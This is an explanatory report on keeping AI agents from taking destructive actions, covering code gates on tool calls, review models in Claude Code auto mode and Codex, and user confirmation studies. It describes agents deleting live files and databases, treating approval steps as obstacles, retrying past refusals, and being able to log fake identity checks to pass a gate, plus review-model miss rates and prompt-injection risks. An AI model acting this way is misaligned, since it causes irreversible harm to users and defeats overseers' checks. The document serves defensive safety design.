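Such messages are useful warnings, and the user can confirm the damage by checking the database or folder. The explanation is much harder to confirm because the model writes it from the text of the session and perhaps its earlier written reasoning, without a complete record of the process that produced the destructive command. The model can therefore write a plausible account from the same evidence an outsider would use. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's responses often include the caveat that it cannot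 introspect reliably.

Models also apologise readily. Anthropic's staff noticed that Opus 5 tended to follow overconfident claims with "theatrical retractions", and sometimes apologised for earlier messages without being asked. Under pressure from a user, it agreed with claims it could identify as false more often than two other recent Claude models did, though less often than the rest. When an angry user asks "why didn't you check?", the model may therefore accept blame that the facts don't support.

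Even an accurate admission can explain very little. A model that says "I guessed instead of verifying" may have done the same in a hundred earlier runs and happened to guess right. The admission doesn't show why the model guessed wrong this time, or whether reading the state would have corrected it.

An explanation of what the software did is easier to test. Anyone can run the September script on a dummy folder with junctions and see whether it follows them. To allow tests of the model's role, the deployer should keep the full session, including every tool call and result. An investigator can then restart the model many times in a copy of the environment, from just before the destructive command, with one detail changed, such as a "production" label added to the database address. If the model stops issuing the command, the missing label probably contributed to the mistake. If it continues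 at the same rate, the label made little difference, regardless of the explanation in the model's apology.

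## Enforcing preconditions in code before a tool runs

A code gate checks every call before it runs, so the check doesn't depend on the model recalling the rule or detecting the danger. But a person has to foresee the danger and express the rule as something software can look up.

### How a code gate works

Suppose a bank lets its agent close an account only if the customer has proved her identity, the balance is zero, and she has picked the account from a list on her screen. When the model writes a call to the closing tool, the gate takes four steps:

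1. The harness intercepts the call before the bank receives it.
2. It finds the conditions for that tool and tests each one against its log, the customer's recorded choice or the bank's data.
3. If every condition is true, it sends the call on. Otherwise it refuses.
4. After a refusal, it returns the reason to the model in place of a result.

```
rules = {
  "find_branch":   [],
  "read_balance":  [identity_verified],
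  "close_account": [identity_verified, balance_is_zero, picked_by_customer]
}

function handle(call):
    if call.tool not in rules:
        return "Refused: this tool has no rule."
    for condition in rules[call.tool]:
        if condition(call.arguments) is not TRUE:    # FALSE or UNKNOWN
            return "Refused: " + condition.explanation
    result = run(call)
    write_to_log(call, result)
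    return result
```

Each condition receives the call's arguments, so `balance_is_zero` tests the account that the call would close. The gate blocks the call if a condition's result is unknown or if the tool has no rule. Blocking tools without rules protects a deployer who adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it.

The gate checks only the calls that go through it. An agent that also has a shell or a direct database connection can delete the account's record without calling `close_account`. The deployer has to remove these other routes or put gates on them too, and the model must not be able to edit the rules or the log.

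A refusal should explain what is wrong with the call so that the model can correct it. When Shan and colleagues gave coding agents the exact reason a call could not work, such as a missing file, the agents corrected 95.0 per cent of the faulty calls in a controlled test and 97.8 per cent in live runs. Some models repeat a failing call indefinitely, so the harness should also count refusals and pass the case to a person after a few.

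### One rule in three places

A deployer can put the same rule in the model's instructions, in code that steers the conversation, or in a check that can block tool calls. Lim and colleagues compared all three in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, using the rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity before any tool call that changes something.

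They used the *τ-Knowledge* benchmark (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which simulates customer service at a fictional bank with 698 internal documents. It has 97 tasks, and a language model plays the customer in each. The agent succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. The median task requires eight correct writes, so one wrong argument in a tool call usually means failure, and even good models have low success rates.

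The bank's standard instructions already tell the agent to verify customers first. The baseline is therefore an ordinary self-check, and the researchers added one of three things to it:

- **Skill files.** Three documents in the system prompt, about 4,600 tokens in all, describe the bank's procedures, including when to verify. The model still decides what to do.
- **A state machine.** Code divides the conversation into phases such as verification, planning and execution, and gives the model different instructions and tools in each.
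- **A tool gate.** The model works as in the baseline, but the harness intercepts any write that comes before a successful verification call and asks the model to verify first.

The table shows results for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. In these runs, each model received exactly the documents it needed. The researchers tested the tool gate only on DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

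| Model | Addition to the baseline | Tasks with an early write | Success rate | Agent's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 41.7% | 0.250 | $0.092 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Skill files | 15.6% | 0.156 | $0.110 |
| Haiku 4.5 | State machine | 11.7% | 0.053 | $0.084 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | None | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Skill files | 5.4% | 0.484 | $0.012 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | State machine | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |
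| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Tool gate | 0.0% | 0.490 | $0.022 |

Written procedures, or skill files, removed Haiku's early writes from 29 tasks and introduced them in 4 others. Haiku also completed fewer tasks, perhaps because the extra text repeated what it already had and distracted it. When Haiku had to search for its documents, as most deployed agents do, skill files cut early writes from 12.5 to 1.0 per cent with no loss of success. Models that seldom broke the rule showed no measurable improvement. Across five models, each tested with and without search, skill files significantly reduced early writes in three of the ten combinations.

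### Why the state machine failed

The state machine looks stricter than a written procedure because code enforces it. At each turn, the code chooses a phase from stored flags, such as whether the customer has passed verification. If the conversation is in the execution phase and that flag is false, the code sends the model back to the verification phase.

The code uses this check to choose the phase but never compares the write itself with the flag. It chooses phases by rough rules and is sometimes wrong. If it judges that the conversation is in an advice or confirmation phase when the model issues a write, the write goes through. Lim and colleagues found that in one combination, DeepSeek-v4-Flash with search, the state machine raised the share of tasks with an early write from 2.1 to 9.5 per cent.

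It also hindered the model. Each phase offered only some of the tools, and if the model replied with text where the phase required a tool call, the code made it try again. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the share of tasks in which the agent repeated a failing call at least four times in a row rose from 1.1 to 6.7 per cent. The share of writes with correct arguments fell from 72.2 to 53.3 per cent, which accounts for at least some of the lost successes.

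The tool gate avoids both problems because it checks the write itself. A wrong guess about the phase can't let a write bypass the check, and the model keeps all its tools.

### How much the tool gate result shows

In the gated runs, all 467 writes came after a successful verification call. The code enforces this order, so the result mainly confirms that the gate worked as designed. The success rate is more informative, because a gate could easily have confused the model or stopped it from finishing. The rate was 0.490 with the gate and 0.462 in the baseline, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs.

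This result comes from one model, with one run per task and no searching. DeepSeek-v4-Pro was an easy case, since it broke the rule in only about four of the 93 baseline tasks. A gate on Haiku would have to interrupt roughly ten times as many, and Haiku might not recover as well. A deployer with a weaker model should measure task success again rather than assume that the gate won't reduce it.

The gated agent cost about two and a half times as much per task as the baseline. Lim and colleagues attribute this to longer conversations when the gate makes the agent verify first. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if only the 4 per cent of tasks with early writes had become longer, each would have had to cost more than 30 times the usual amount. The difference is just over one US cent per task, which is small compared with the cost of changing the wrong person's account.

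The simulated customer also affects the rates. With GPT-4o mini playing the customer, the baseline agent on another model, Qwen3.5-Flash, wrote too early in 32.0 per cent of tasks. With the stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the customer, it did so in 10.4 per cent, and the apparent benefit of skill files disappeared. The weaker simulated customer did less to move the identity check along, so more conversations reached a write without one. Real customers vary in the same way, so a deployer can't expect a benchmark's early-write rate to hold in service. The tool gate's guarantee doesn't depend on the customer, although the number of calls it refuses does.

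"Write" is also a broad category in this study. It includes every call through a wrapper that gives the agent access to most of the bank's internal tools, and the sample tasks published by Shi and colleagues also use that wrapper to look up accounts and past disputes. Some of Haiku's early writes may therefore have been early reads, which the bank's policy also forbids. Transfers to a human count as writes as well. If a deployer's gate blocked everything the study counts as a write, a customer who failed the identity check could not reach a person, so transfers need an exemption.

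### What the verification call proves

The gate tests whether an earlier verification call succeeded. Whether that establishes the customer's identity depends on what the call does.

Under the policy that Shi and colleagues publish, the model itself looks up the customer's record and checks that the customer can correctly give two of four details (date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address). It then calls a logging tool, `log_verification`, which adds the information to the bank's verification records. The policy does not specify whether this tool compares anything. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests agents at the same fictional bank against fraudsters, likewise describes a check of two out of four details followed by a log entry.

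A model could pass the gate without verifying the customer, whether or not the tool checks the details it receives. If the tool only stores them, the model can log a verification that never took place. If the tool compares them with the customer's record, the model has usually just read that record and can copy the correct date of birth from it, even if the customer gave only her name. A refusal makes this more likely, because it shows that the model needs only a successful logging call to proceed.

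Verification can also take place without being recorded. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating automatic checkers for agent tasks, took a correct run from this benchmark and removed only the logging call and its result. The customer still gave her date of birth and address when asked. The benchmark's official checker rejected the edited run because the database contained no verification record. Since the benchmark scores the final database, an agent that logged the right details without asking for them would presumably pass.

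So the zero early writes in 467 show only that the agent always logged a verification first, not that it verified anyone. That may be acceptable for a low-stakes change, since the gate still stops a model that skips both the check and the log entry. For an irreversible action, the evidence should come from a source the model can't write to. The harness could show the customer a form, compare her answers with the bank's data and record the result itself, without giving the model the details or access to the log.

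The verification record should also name the customer. As the study describes it, the gate checks only whether a verification came earlier in the conversation, so an agent that verified one customer and then changed another's account would pass. It would be better to check that the account being changed belongs to the customer named in the record, which is easy to do in code.

Even an honest check of two details proves only that the caller knows them. *FraudBench* includes criminals who have obtained personal data by phishing and may answer correctly. The deployer can require stronger evidence, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, without changing the rest of the gate.

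### Rules about order

A gate can also check a customer's claim about what has already happened. In one task, an agent files a dispute over a transaction and the system reports that the dispute is under review. The customer later claims the bank has approved it and asks for the money. Shi and colleagues found that many agents paid without checking the dispute's status. They attribute about 4 per cent of all failures to this kind of misplaced trust. A gate on the payment tool could prevent this error by requiring the status "approved" in the bank's own records.

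Such a rule is usually better written as a condition on the current state than as a fixed sequence. At the fictional bank, a customer can't get a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending. Shi and colleagues describe the solution as resolving the dispute before requesting the increase, while Lim and colleagues' state machine puts the increase first and the dispute afterwards. Both orders can work, and the condition "no dispute is pending when the agent requests the increase" allows both while blocking only requests that would fail.

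The state machine sorted requests by keywords, which is fragile. For example, one rule put any task containing "open" before any task containing "clos", but a request to "close the account I opened in May" contains both.

A harder problem arises when an action is correct by itself but blocks a later one. One simulated customer asks to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. The bank won't open a business account for anyone who has a closed account on record. It also won't open the new savings account unless the customer has an account at least 14 days old, and after the closures the customer's oldest account would be 12 days old.

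A gate that tests each call separately would allow the first closure, because that closure is valid on its own. It would refuse to open the business account only later, after the first account had been closed. To prevent this, the harness needs a list of what the customer still wants. The state machine had such a list, with openings before closures, and this part of its design is worth keeping even though its overall results were poor. A gate could refuse any closure while the list still contains an opening. But the model writes the list from the conversation, so the list can be incomplete.

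### Commands, edits and false beliefs about files

Unlike a bank's agent, which has a limited set of tools, each with a clear purpose, a coding agent can run almost any shell command. Nobody can write a rule for each command, but deployers can still use general checks that apply to all of them.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a verifier that runs three such checks before a command takes effect. It has the shell parse the command without running it, looks for the program on the machine, and compares the command's options with those in the program's help text. The test set contained 1,986 valid commands and four equally large groups of invalid ones, made by altering commands in specific ways. The verifier caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. A check took about 2.5 milliseconds.

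The first two checks are exact, because the shell can either parse a command or not, and a program is either installed or not. They caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. That share reflects the design of the test set, in which two of the four groups contained exactly these errors. All 198 false rejections came from the options check, which rejected a valid command whenever the verifier had failed to extract one of its options from the help text.

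Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when an exact check fails and warning when the options look wrong. This is a good division for ordinary commands. He also reduced the false alarms to 7.0 per cent by ignoring one ambiguous type of option, without missing any more errors. But no invalid command in the test set contained such an option, so in practice this change could let some errors through.

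Code edits are more worrying because a wrong edit often produces no error message. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to Python files, specified the correct result of each in advance, then changed the files slightly before applying the edits, either by altering the indentation or by adding or removing lines above the target.

| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly without an error |
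|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0.0% | 99.1% |

When the code had shifted by one line, edits by line number overwrote the wrong code in almost every file. Edits that located code by exact quotation often failed to match, but this left the file unchanged, and the agent could read it again. Approximate matching went wrong silently 39 per cent of the time when an edit had several parts, though it looks like a good compromise for single-part edits.

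The same lesson applies to irreversible actions outside programming. A tool that closes "account 2 in the list" will close the wrong account if the list changes. If the tool instead takes the account number and opening date, the gate can check that they match and block the call if they don't. The account's state can still change after this check, which is a reason for the service to check as well.

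StateMirror, a detector built by Shan and colleagues, looks for an agent's false beliefs about its workspace. In one of their examples, an agent writes code that imports `env` from a module, but the module contains only `Env`. StateMirror reads the proposed code, extracts the assumption that `env` exists, inspects the module without running it, and reports the mismatch. Most of the faulty calls in their survey relied on files or names that didn't exist, so a fairly small set of tests can catch many of them.

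They evaluated it on 2,508 expert-labelled actions. About 6 per cent of the calls it flagged were acceptable. It outperformed every language model they tried as a judge, and it took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with nearly 18 seconds for the strongest judge.

In live use on 79 tasks, StateMirror reduced running time by 15.8 per cent and token use by 11.8 per cent, while the agents solved about as many tasks as before. The gain is mostly in efficiency, because a call that relies on a missing file usually fails anyway, with an error message and no damage. StateMirror also misses about 28 per cent of faulty calls, which is far too many for it to be the only check before an irreversible action.

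### Code cannot decide what the user meant

Althoubi states that his verifier has no access to the model's intent and does not check whether a change is the right one. The command that emptied the developer's live database in July would probably have passed the verifier, because the program existed and the option was real. StateMirror probably would not have blocked it either, because the database existed. A rule against passing a production address as a shadow database would have stopped the command, but someone would have had to know about that danger first.

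Intent is harder for code to check than form, existence or order because intent is seldom recorded. One simulated customer at the fictional bank asks to close her credit card because the annual fee is too high. Bank policy sets four conditions for closing a card: no pending dispute, no replacement card on its way, a minimum account age and no outstanding balance. She owes $75. Once she pays it, she meets all four conditions, and a gate that checks them would let the agent close the card.

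The right outcome in this task is to keep the card open. The customer doesn't know that the bank can waive the fee for a year, and she gladly accepts when the agent offers. Before the offer, nothing in the database shows that she would accept. The gate could block the closure until the agent records a reason, as the bank's procedure requires, but it could not check whether the reason was true or whether the agent had drawn the right conclusion from it.

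Code can check a tool call against an exact choice by the user, such as a list of approved machines. If the harness has only a sentence such as "close my old savings account", the user has to interpret it, or a review model can if the deployer accepts that the model will sometimes be wrong.

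## Having a second model review the action

Unlike code, a language model can judge what a user meant by a request like "clean up my branches". The acting model can do this too, but it is also trying to finish a task. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this pressures Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A separate review model only has to decide whether one call should run, and the deployer can test and improve it without changing the agent.

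A second model's review is less independent if it reads the acting model's account of why an action is safe, because it may adopt the same mistake. The deployer therefore has to choose carefully what the second model reads.

### How auto mode handles a call

In Claude Code's auto mode, a review model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. A tool call goes through these steps:

1. The harness applies fixed rules. Users can write rules that always block a command, always allow it or always ask. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would cover arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command. Otherwise, the most dangerous calls would never reach the review model.
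2. Calls that only read or search run at once, and so do most edits to files inside the project.
3. Almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the starting of subagents, goes to the first stage of review. The review model answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the call, the same model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. The harness blocks the call only if this second stage also rejects it.

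Most calls pass the first stage, so Anthropic uses reasoning only on the few that don't. Narrow allow rules remain a gap. Anthropic warns that a rule for an apparently safe command can let through an unforeseen destructive argument, and it offers a setting that suspends these rules too.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. The limit is needed because each new attempt is another chance for a dangerous call to get through. If the reviewer missed 17 per cent of dangerous calls and its misses were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower.

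The original version ended the process at this limit if no user was present. The harness now blocks the call and lets the agent continue, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* (product documentation as of November 2026). An unattended agent can therefore keep trying, which is a good reason to give it fewer permissions. If the review model returns no usable verdict, the harness blocks the call, as it should with any unknown result.

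### What the review model reads

The review model reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls except simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's prose and tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the review model's input so that the agent's justifications cannot influence the review. If the agent wrongly treats a folder as its own, its prose will include that error, and a review model that reads it may repeat the error. Anthropic also removes tool results because they may contain hidden instructions. If those instructions hijack the agent, the review model still judges the harmful call without having read them. A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

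When Anthropic also gave the review model the agent's prose and the tool results, the model got worse at catching overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

With this design, the review model often cannot tell where a target's name came from. When an agent told to "cancel my job" proposes to delete job abc123, it may have found that name in a list of the user's jobs, picked a similar one that belongs to a colleague, or made it up. The review model is not shown the list because it is a tool result. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that risky actions may get through when the review model lacks context about the environment.

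This limited view matters less when the user has been precise. In the case of the three virtual machines, the user had named the targets, so a review model could still have noticed that machine 5 was not among them. It would have had more trouble with the 48,218 files that Claude Code deleted in September. It could have read the deletion script and the request to replace the test copy, but it would have needed a directory listing to see the links to the live files.

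Subagents can make a task look more authorised than it is. A subagent takes its instructions from the main agent, and a review model that watches only the subagent would treat those instructions as the user's own. The harness therefore runs a review when the main agent hands over the task, while the user's request is still visible. It runs another when the subagent finishes, but by then it can only attach a warning.

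*Ajar* (2026) reports an outside test of how much weight auto mode gives the user's messages. The test used an instruction in the agent's system prompt to make it propose chosen calls, and recorded auto mode's verdicts. When the same instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. This is roughly what the design intends, since the user had now asked for the action. But people also paste emails and web pages into their messages, and could authorise an action that way without noticing.

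### The figures of March 2026

Anthropic tested the review model on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, the 52 real overeager actions mentioned earlier, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

| | False-block rate, real calls | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

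For every 10,000 acceptable calls, the first stage alone would stop 850, and the two stages together stop 40. The second stage can only release calls, so it was bound to reduce false blocks and add misses. How well it chooses follows from the figures. Let *m*₁ be the first stage's miss rate and *r* the share of flagged dangerous actions that the second stage releases. The overall miss rate is then

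*m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *r*

With *m* = 0.17 and *m*₁ = 0.066, *r* is about 0.11. The second stage releases about 95 per cent of the harmless calls it receives and about 11 per cent of the dangerous ones. This is a good trade-off for ordinary commands, because a false block interrupts work and most mistakes are easy to fix, but a poor one for irreversible actions. A deployer who builds a similar system could let the second stage release only reversible calls and have the system ask the user about any irreversible call that the first stage flags.

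The 17 per cent, or nine misses in 52, is a rough estimate. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a small sample, gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The review model missed 9 of 52 such actions, so the 95 per cent interval for its miss rate runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The first stage's 6.6 per cent is equally uncertain. It equals 3.4 actions out of 52, which is not a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

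The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a model may also find harder to notice. At the same reviewer miss rate, an acting model that proposes dangerous actions more often will cause more accidents.

Anthropic considers the result much better for users who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably worse for those who read every command carefully.

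### When a remark passes for consent

When the review model wrongly approves a dangerous action, it usually identifies the danger but treats a remark like "Clean up the PR" as consent. According to Anthropic, it also sometimes relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

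The current rules define consent more precisely. Anthropic distinguishes hard denies, which no request can override, from soft denies, which a specific request can. To override a soft deny, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't identify the branch. Permission covers one action unless the user grants standing permission. These rules directly address the usual miss, but a model has to interpret them and can still get them wrong.

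Prohibitions also depend on the conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the review model blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides the reason for it no longer applies. But the ban exists only as a message that the review model rereads at each check, so it may be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's context. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule in code for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

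Review models can judge permission well when it is written down clearly. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios, each pairing one operation, such as a refund, with four versions of the evidence. Two versions permitted the operation and two did not, so a model that blocked every operation would be wrong half the time. They tested eight review configurations on 160 of these cases. Two of them, the general model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, made no mistakes. A third, built to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, so a deployer cannot simply reuse a content filter to check permission.

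These perfect scores are consistent with Anthropic's 17 per cent. The evidence in the scenarios includes details such as the scope of a grant, who issued it and whether anyone has withdrawn it. The instruction "Clean up the PR" contains no such details, so reading it more carefully can't reveal them.

Jing and colleagues also found that a review model can have a low miss rate by accident. When they asked a smaller model for a structured written review, it let no forbidden operation through, but in 58 of the 80 cases this was only because the software could not read its answer. It also allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. Forcing the answers into a fixed format raised that number to 71, and the model still let no forbidden operation through. Deployers should log unreadable verdicts separately from refusals, because they may otherwise mistake formatting failures for strict review.

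### Giving the review model facts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes several changes to the review. One applies to commands that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, which returns files to an earlier saved version. Before such a command, the harness runs `git status` itself and shows the review model whether the repository contains uncommitted changes or new files.

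Without this information, the review model had to guess whether the command would destroy anything, and then judge whether the user had agreed to it. Now it is given the first answer and only has to judge whether the user agreed. Because the harness runs the check, the agent cannot skip it or misreport the result. According to Anthropic, the check also covers new files that the repository's own settings would hide.

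However, `git status` by default omits files that the project has set git to ignore, which often include password files. It might therefore not list the `.env.old` file that three of four agents deleted in the test by Qu and colleagues. A clean status means there is no unsaved work among the files git checks, but the directory may still contain other files worth keeping.

Another August change has the review check whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, since a push that is routine for one destination can be a leak at another. Claude Code also blocks a forced deletion of a folder if the command gives the target as a variable, as in `rm -rf "$VAR"`, and the conversation doesn't show what the variable contains. The agent can retry with the full path written out, which the review model can compare with the request.

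Deployers can supply further facts through a hook, a script of their own that the harness runs at a set point. A hook that runs after a tool call can attach a note to the result, and the review model reads the note as information from the application. For example, the hook could look up who owns job abc123 and add the owner's name. This gives the review model the one fact it needs without showing it the rest of the tool's output.

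Once a fact is available, code can sometimes decide without a model. Claude Code now handles the worst deletions this way. If the harness recognises an `rm` command aimed at the user's home folder or the root of the disk, it skips the review model and asks the user in the terminal. It refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The harness can miss such a command, and the check doesn't cover other programs that delete files.

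*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a research harness that can roll back a command if the approver blocks it. In principle, an approver could then judge what the command changed instead of predicting it. This can work for files in a container, but not for an email or a payment.

### The present defaults

Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode. From version 2.1.283, Anthropic makes it the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, on every plan and with every cloud provider. There are exceptions:

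- A different default in the user's own settings stays in force.
- Organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in manual mode.
- From version 2.1.302, so do scripts and other programs that run the agent without a person and set no mode. In these runs, the harness denies any call that needs approval unless the deployer has provided a way to approve it.

The starting mode therefore depends on the version and the settings, so a deployer should set it explicitly. The review model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so the March error rates are for an older system.

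Anthropic justified the new default mainly by comparing auto mode with human approval, in a study of 1,053 paid testers and in real sessions. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had testers try to mislead their review models, and report that some attempts succeeded.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment. By default, the agent can read files and change those in a designated folder, but it has no network access. Calls that stay within these limits run without review. If a call needs to go beyond them, the agent has to request approval, and OpenAI's review model, Auto-review, can answer instead of the user.

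Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The review model approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reviewed | Most calls other than reads and edits inside the project | Only calls that need to leave the sandbox or otherwise require approval |
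| Material the review model reads | User messages, tool calls, project instructions | User messages, tool calls and their results, the agent's visible messages |
| Additional facts | What the harness or a hook supplies | Read-only checks of its own, which it seldom makes |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then the user decides | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn, then the turn ends |

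According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a user can approve one refused action for a single retry. The review model also assesses the retry and may refuse it again.

Codex can irreversibly delete an uncommitted file in the project folder without any review, because the file is inside the sandbox. In auto mode, a shell command that deletes the same file would normally go to the review model. Codex's review model, however, can read the list where the agent found job abc123. This also exposes it to any hidden instructions in the list, a risk Anthropic chose to avoid.

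OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of real requests that users had approved. It may have been right to block some of the other 0.9 per cent, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. Auto-review also refused 90.3 per cent of invented overeager actions, so it missed 9.7 per cent. Anthropic's auto mode missed 17 per cent, but Anthropic tested it on real cases, so the two rates don't show which system is safer.

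In May 2026, Codex sent approval requests to the user by default rather than to Auto-review, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), a practitioner's guide.

### Research systems

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent system that combines fixed rules with a review model. The rules give each call a risk score from 0 to 1, such as 0.95 for dropping a database. The system runs calls with low scores, rejects those with high scores, and sends the rest to the review model, which labels them safe, unsafe or uncertain. For uncertain calls, a further check assesses whether the call probably came from the user's intention or from a planted instruction.

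Unlike auto mode's review model, this one reads the acting model's recent reasoning so it can follow an attack across several steps. Anthropic's tests suggest that reading this reasoning makes overeager actions harder to catch. The final check has a related weakness because it considers only two explanations. If an honest agent misunderstands "clean up my branches", nobody has planted an instruction, so the check may well attribute the deletion to the user. The rules also block the highest-scoring calls before any model reads the request, even if the user explicitly asked for them.

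The system reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38 per cent on average compared with an unprotected agent. It also filters inputs, restricts tools and restores earlier states, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the review model.

The order of the checks determines which errors a review model can correct. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) also applies rules first and consults an optional model about ambiguous calls, but it keeps the stricter of the two verdicts. The model can therefore catch what the rules missed but cannot undo their false alarms. If the model is unreachable, the system asks for further review, for example by a person. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) takes the opposite approach, like auto mode's second stage. A strict audit flags calls that depart from a plan, and a reasoning model that never reads tool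 results decides which flagged calls to allow.

Keeping the stricter verdict is safer for irreversible actions, but it can block many legitimate ones. Jing and colleagues also tested review models on 1,215 requests from published examples of access-control policies. The best model wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Adding a second model and requiring both to agree removed the wrong approval but vetoed 171 of the 767 requests the policies permitted. Neither model was really necessary in that test, because the policies were written in formal languages that ordinary software could evaluate exactly.

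## Asking the user to confirm

The user who made a vague request can usually explain what it meant, which neither code nor a review model can establish. A confirmation prompt works only if the user knows the answer.

### Consent and facts

The user knows what she intended and often knows things that no system records. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a colleague's branch. Git can show that the colleague worked on it yesterday, but perhaps only the user knows that the company cancelled the project this morning.

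The user is much less likely to know technical facts about the target. A database address such as `db-7f3a.internal` doesn't show whether the database is in production. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. Prompts usually show a command rather than its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

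Giving consent is different from checking a fact. A user who agrees to delete her colleague's branch authorises the deletion, provided she has the right to decide, but her confirming that a database is a test database doesn't make it one. The harness should look up such facts wherever a record exists, such as the deployer's list of production addresses, because the record is more reliable than the user's guess. It should ask her only for consent.

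### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for making auto mode the default is a study it published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

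The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's review model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
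| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 143 + 937 − 137 = 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. The commands that the review model allowed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

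A person might still add something to a review model. The testers had to answer one prompt after another, and the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They might have done better if auto mode had shown them only the few commands it was unsure about.

The testers also didn't own the project, so they had little to lose and probably knew nothing about it that the review model could not learn. The test therefore provides little evidence about mistakes that only a user can recognise, such as deleting a branch she wanted to keep. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, although not for what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

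Anthropic sells the product it tested. It doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the study compares miss rates but not false-block rates. Willison also points out that auto mode would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they give plans more thought than single commands. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangers.

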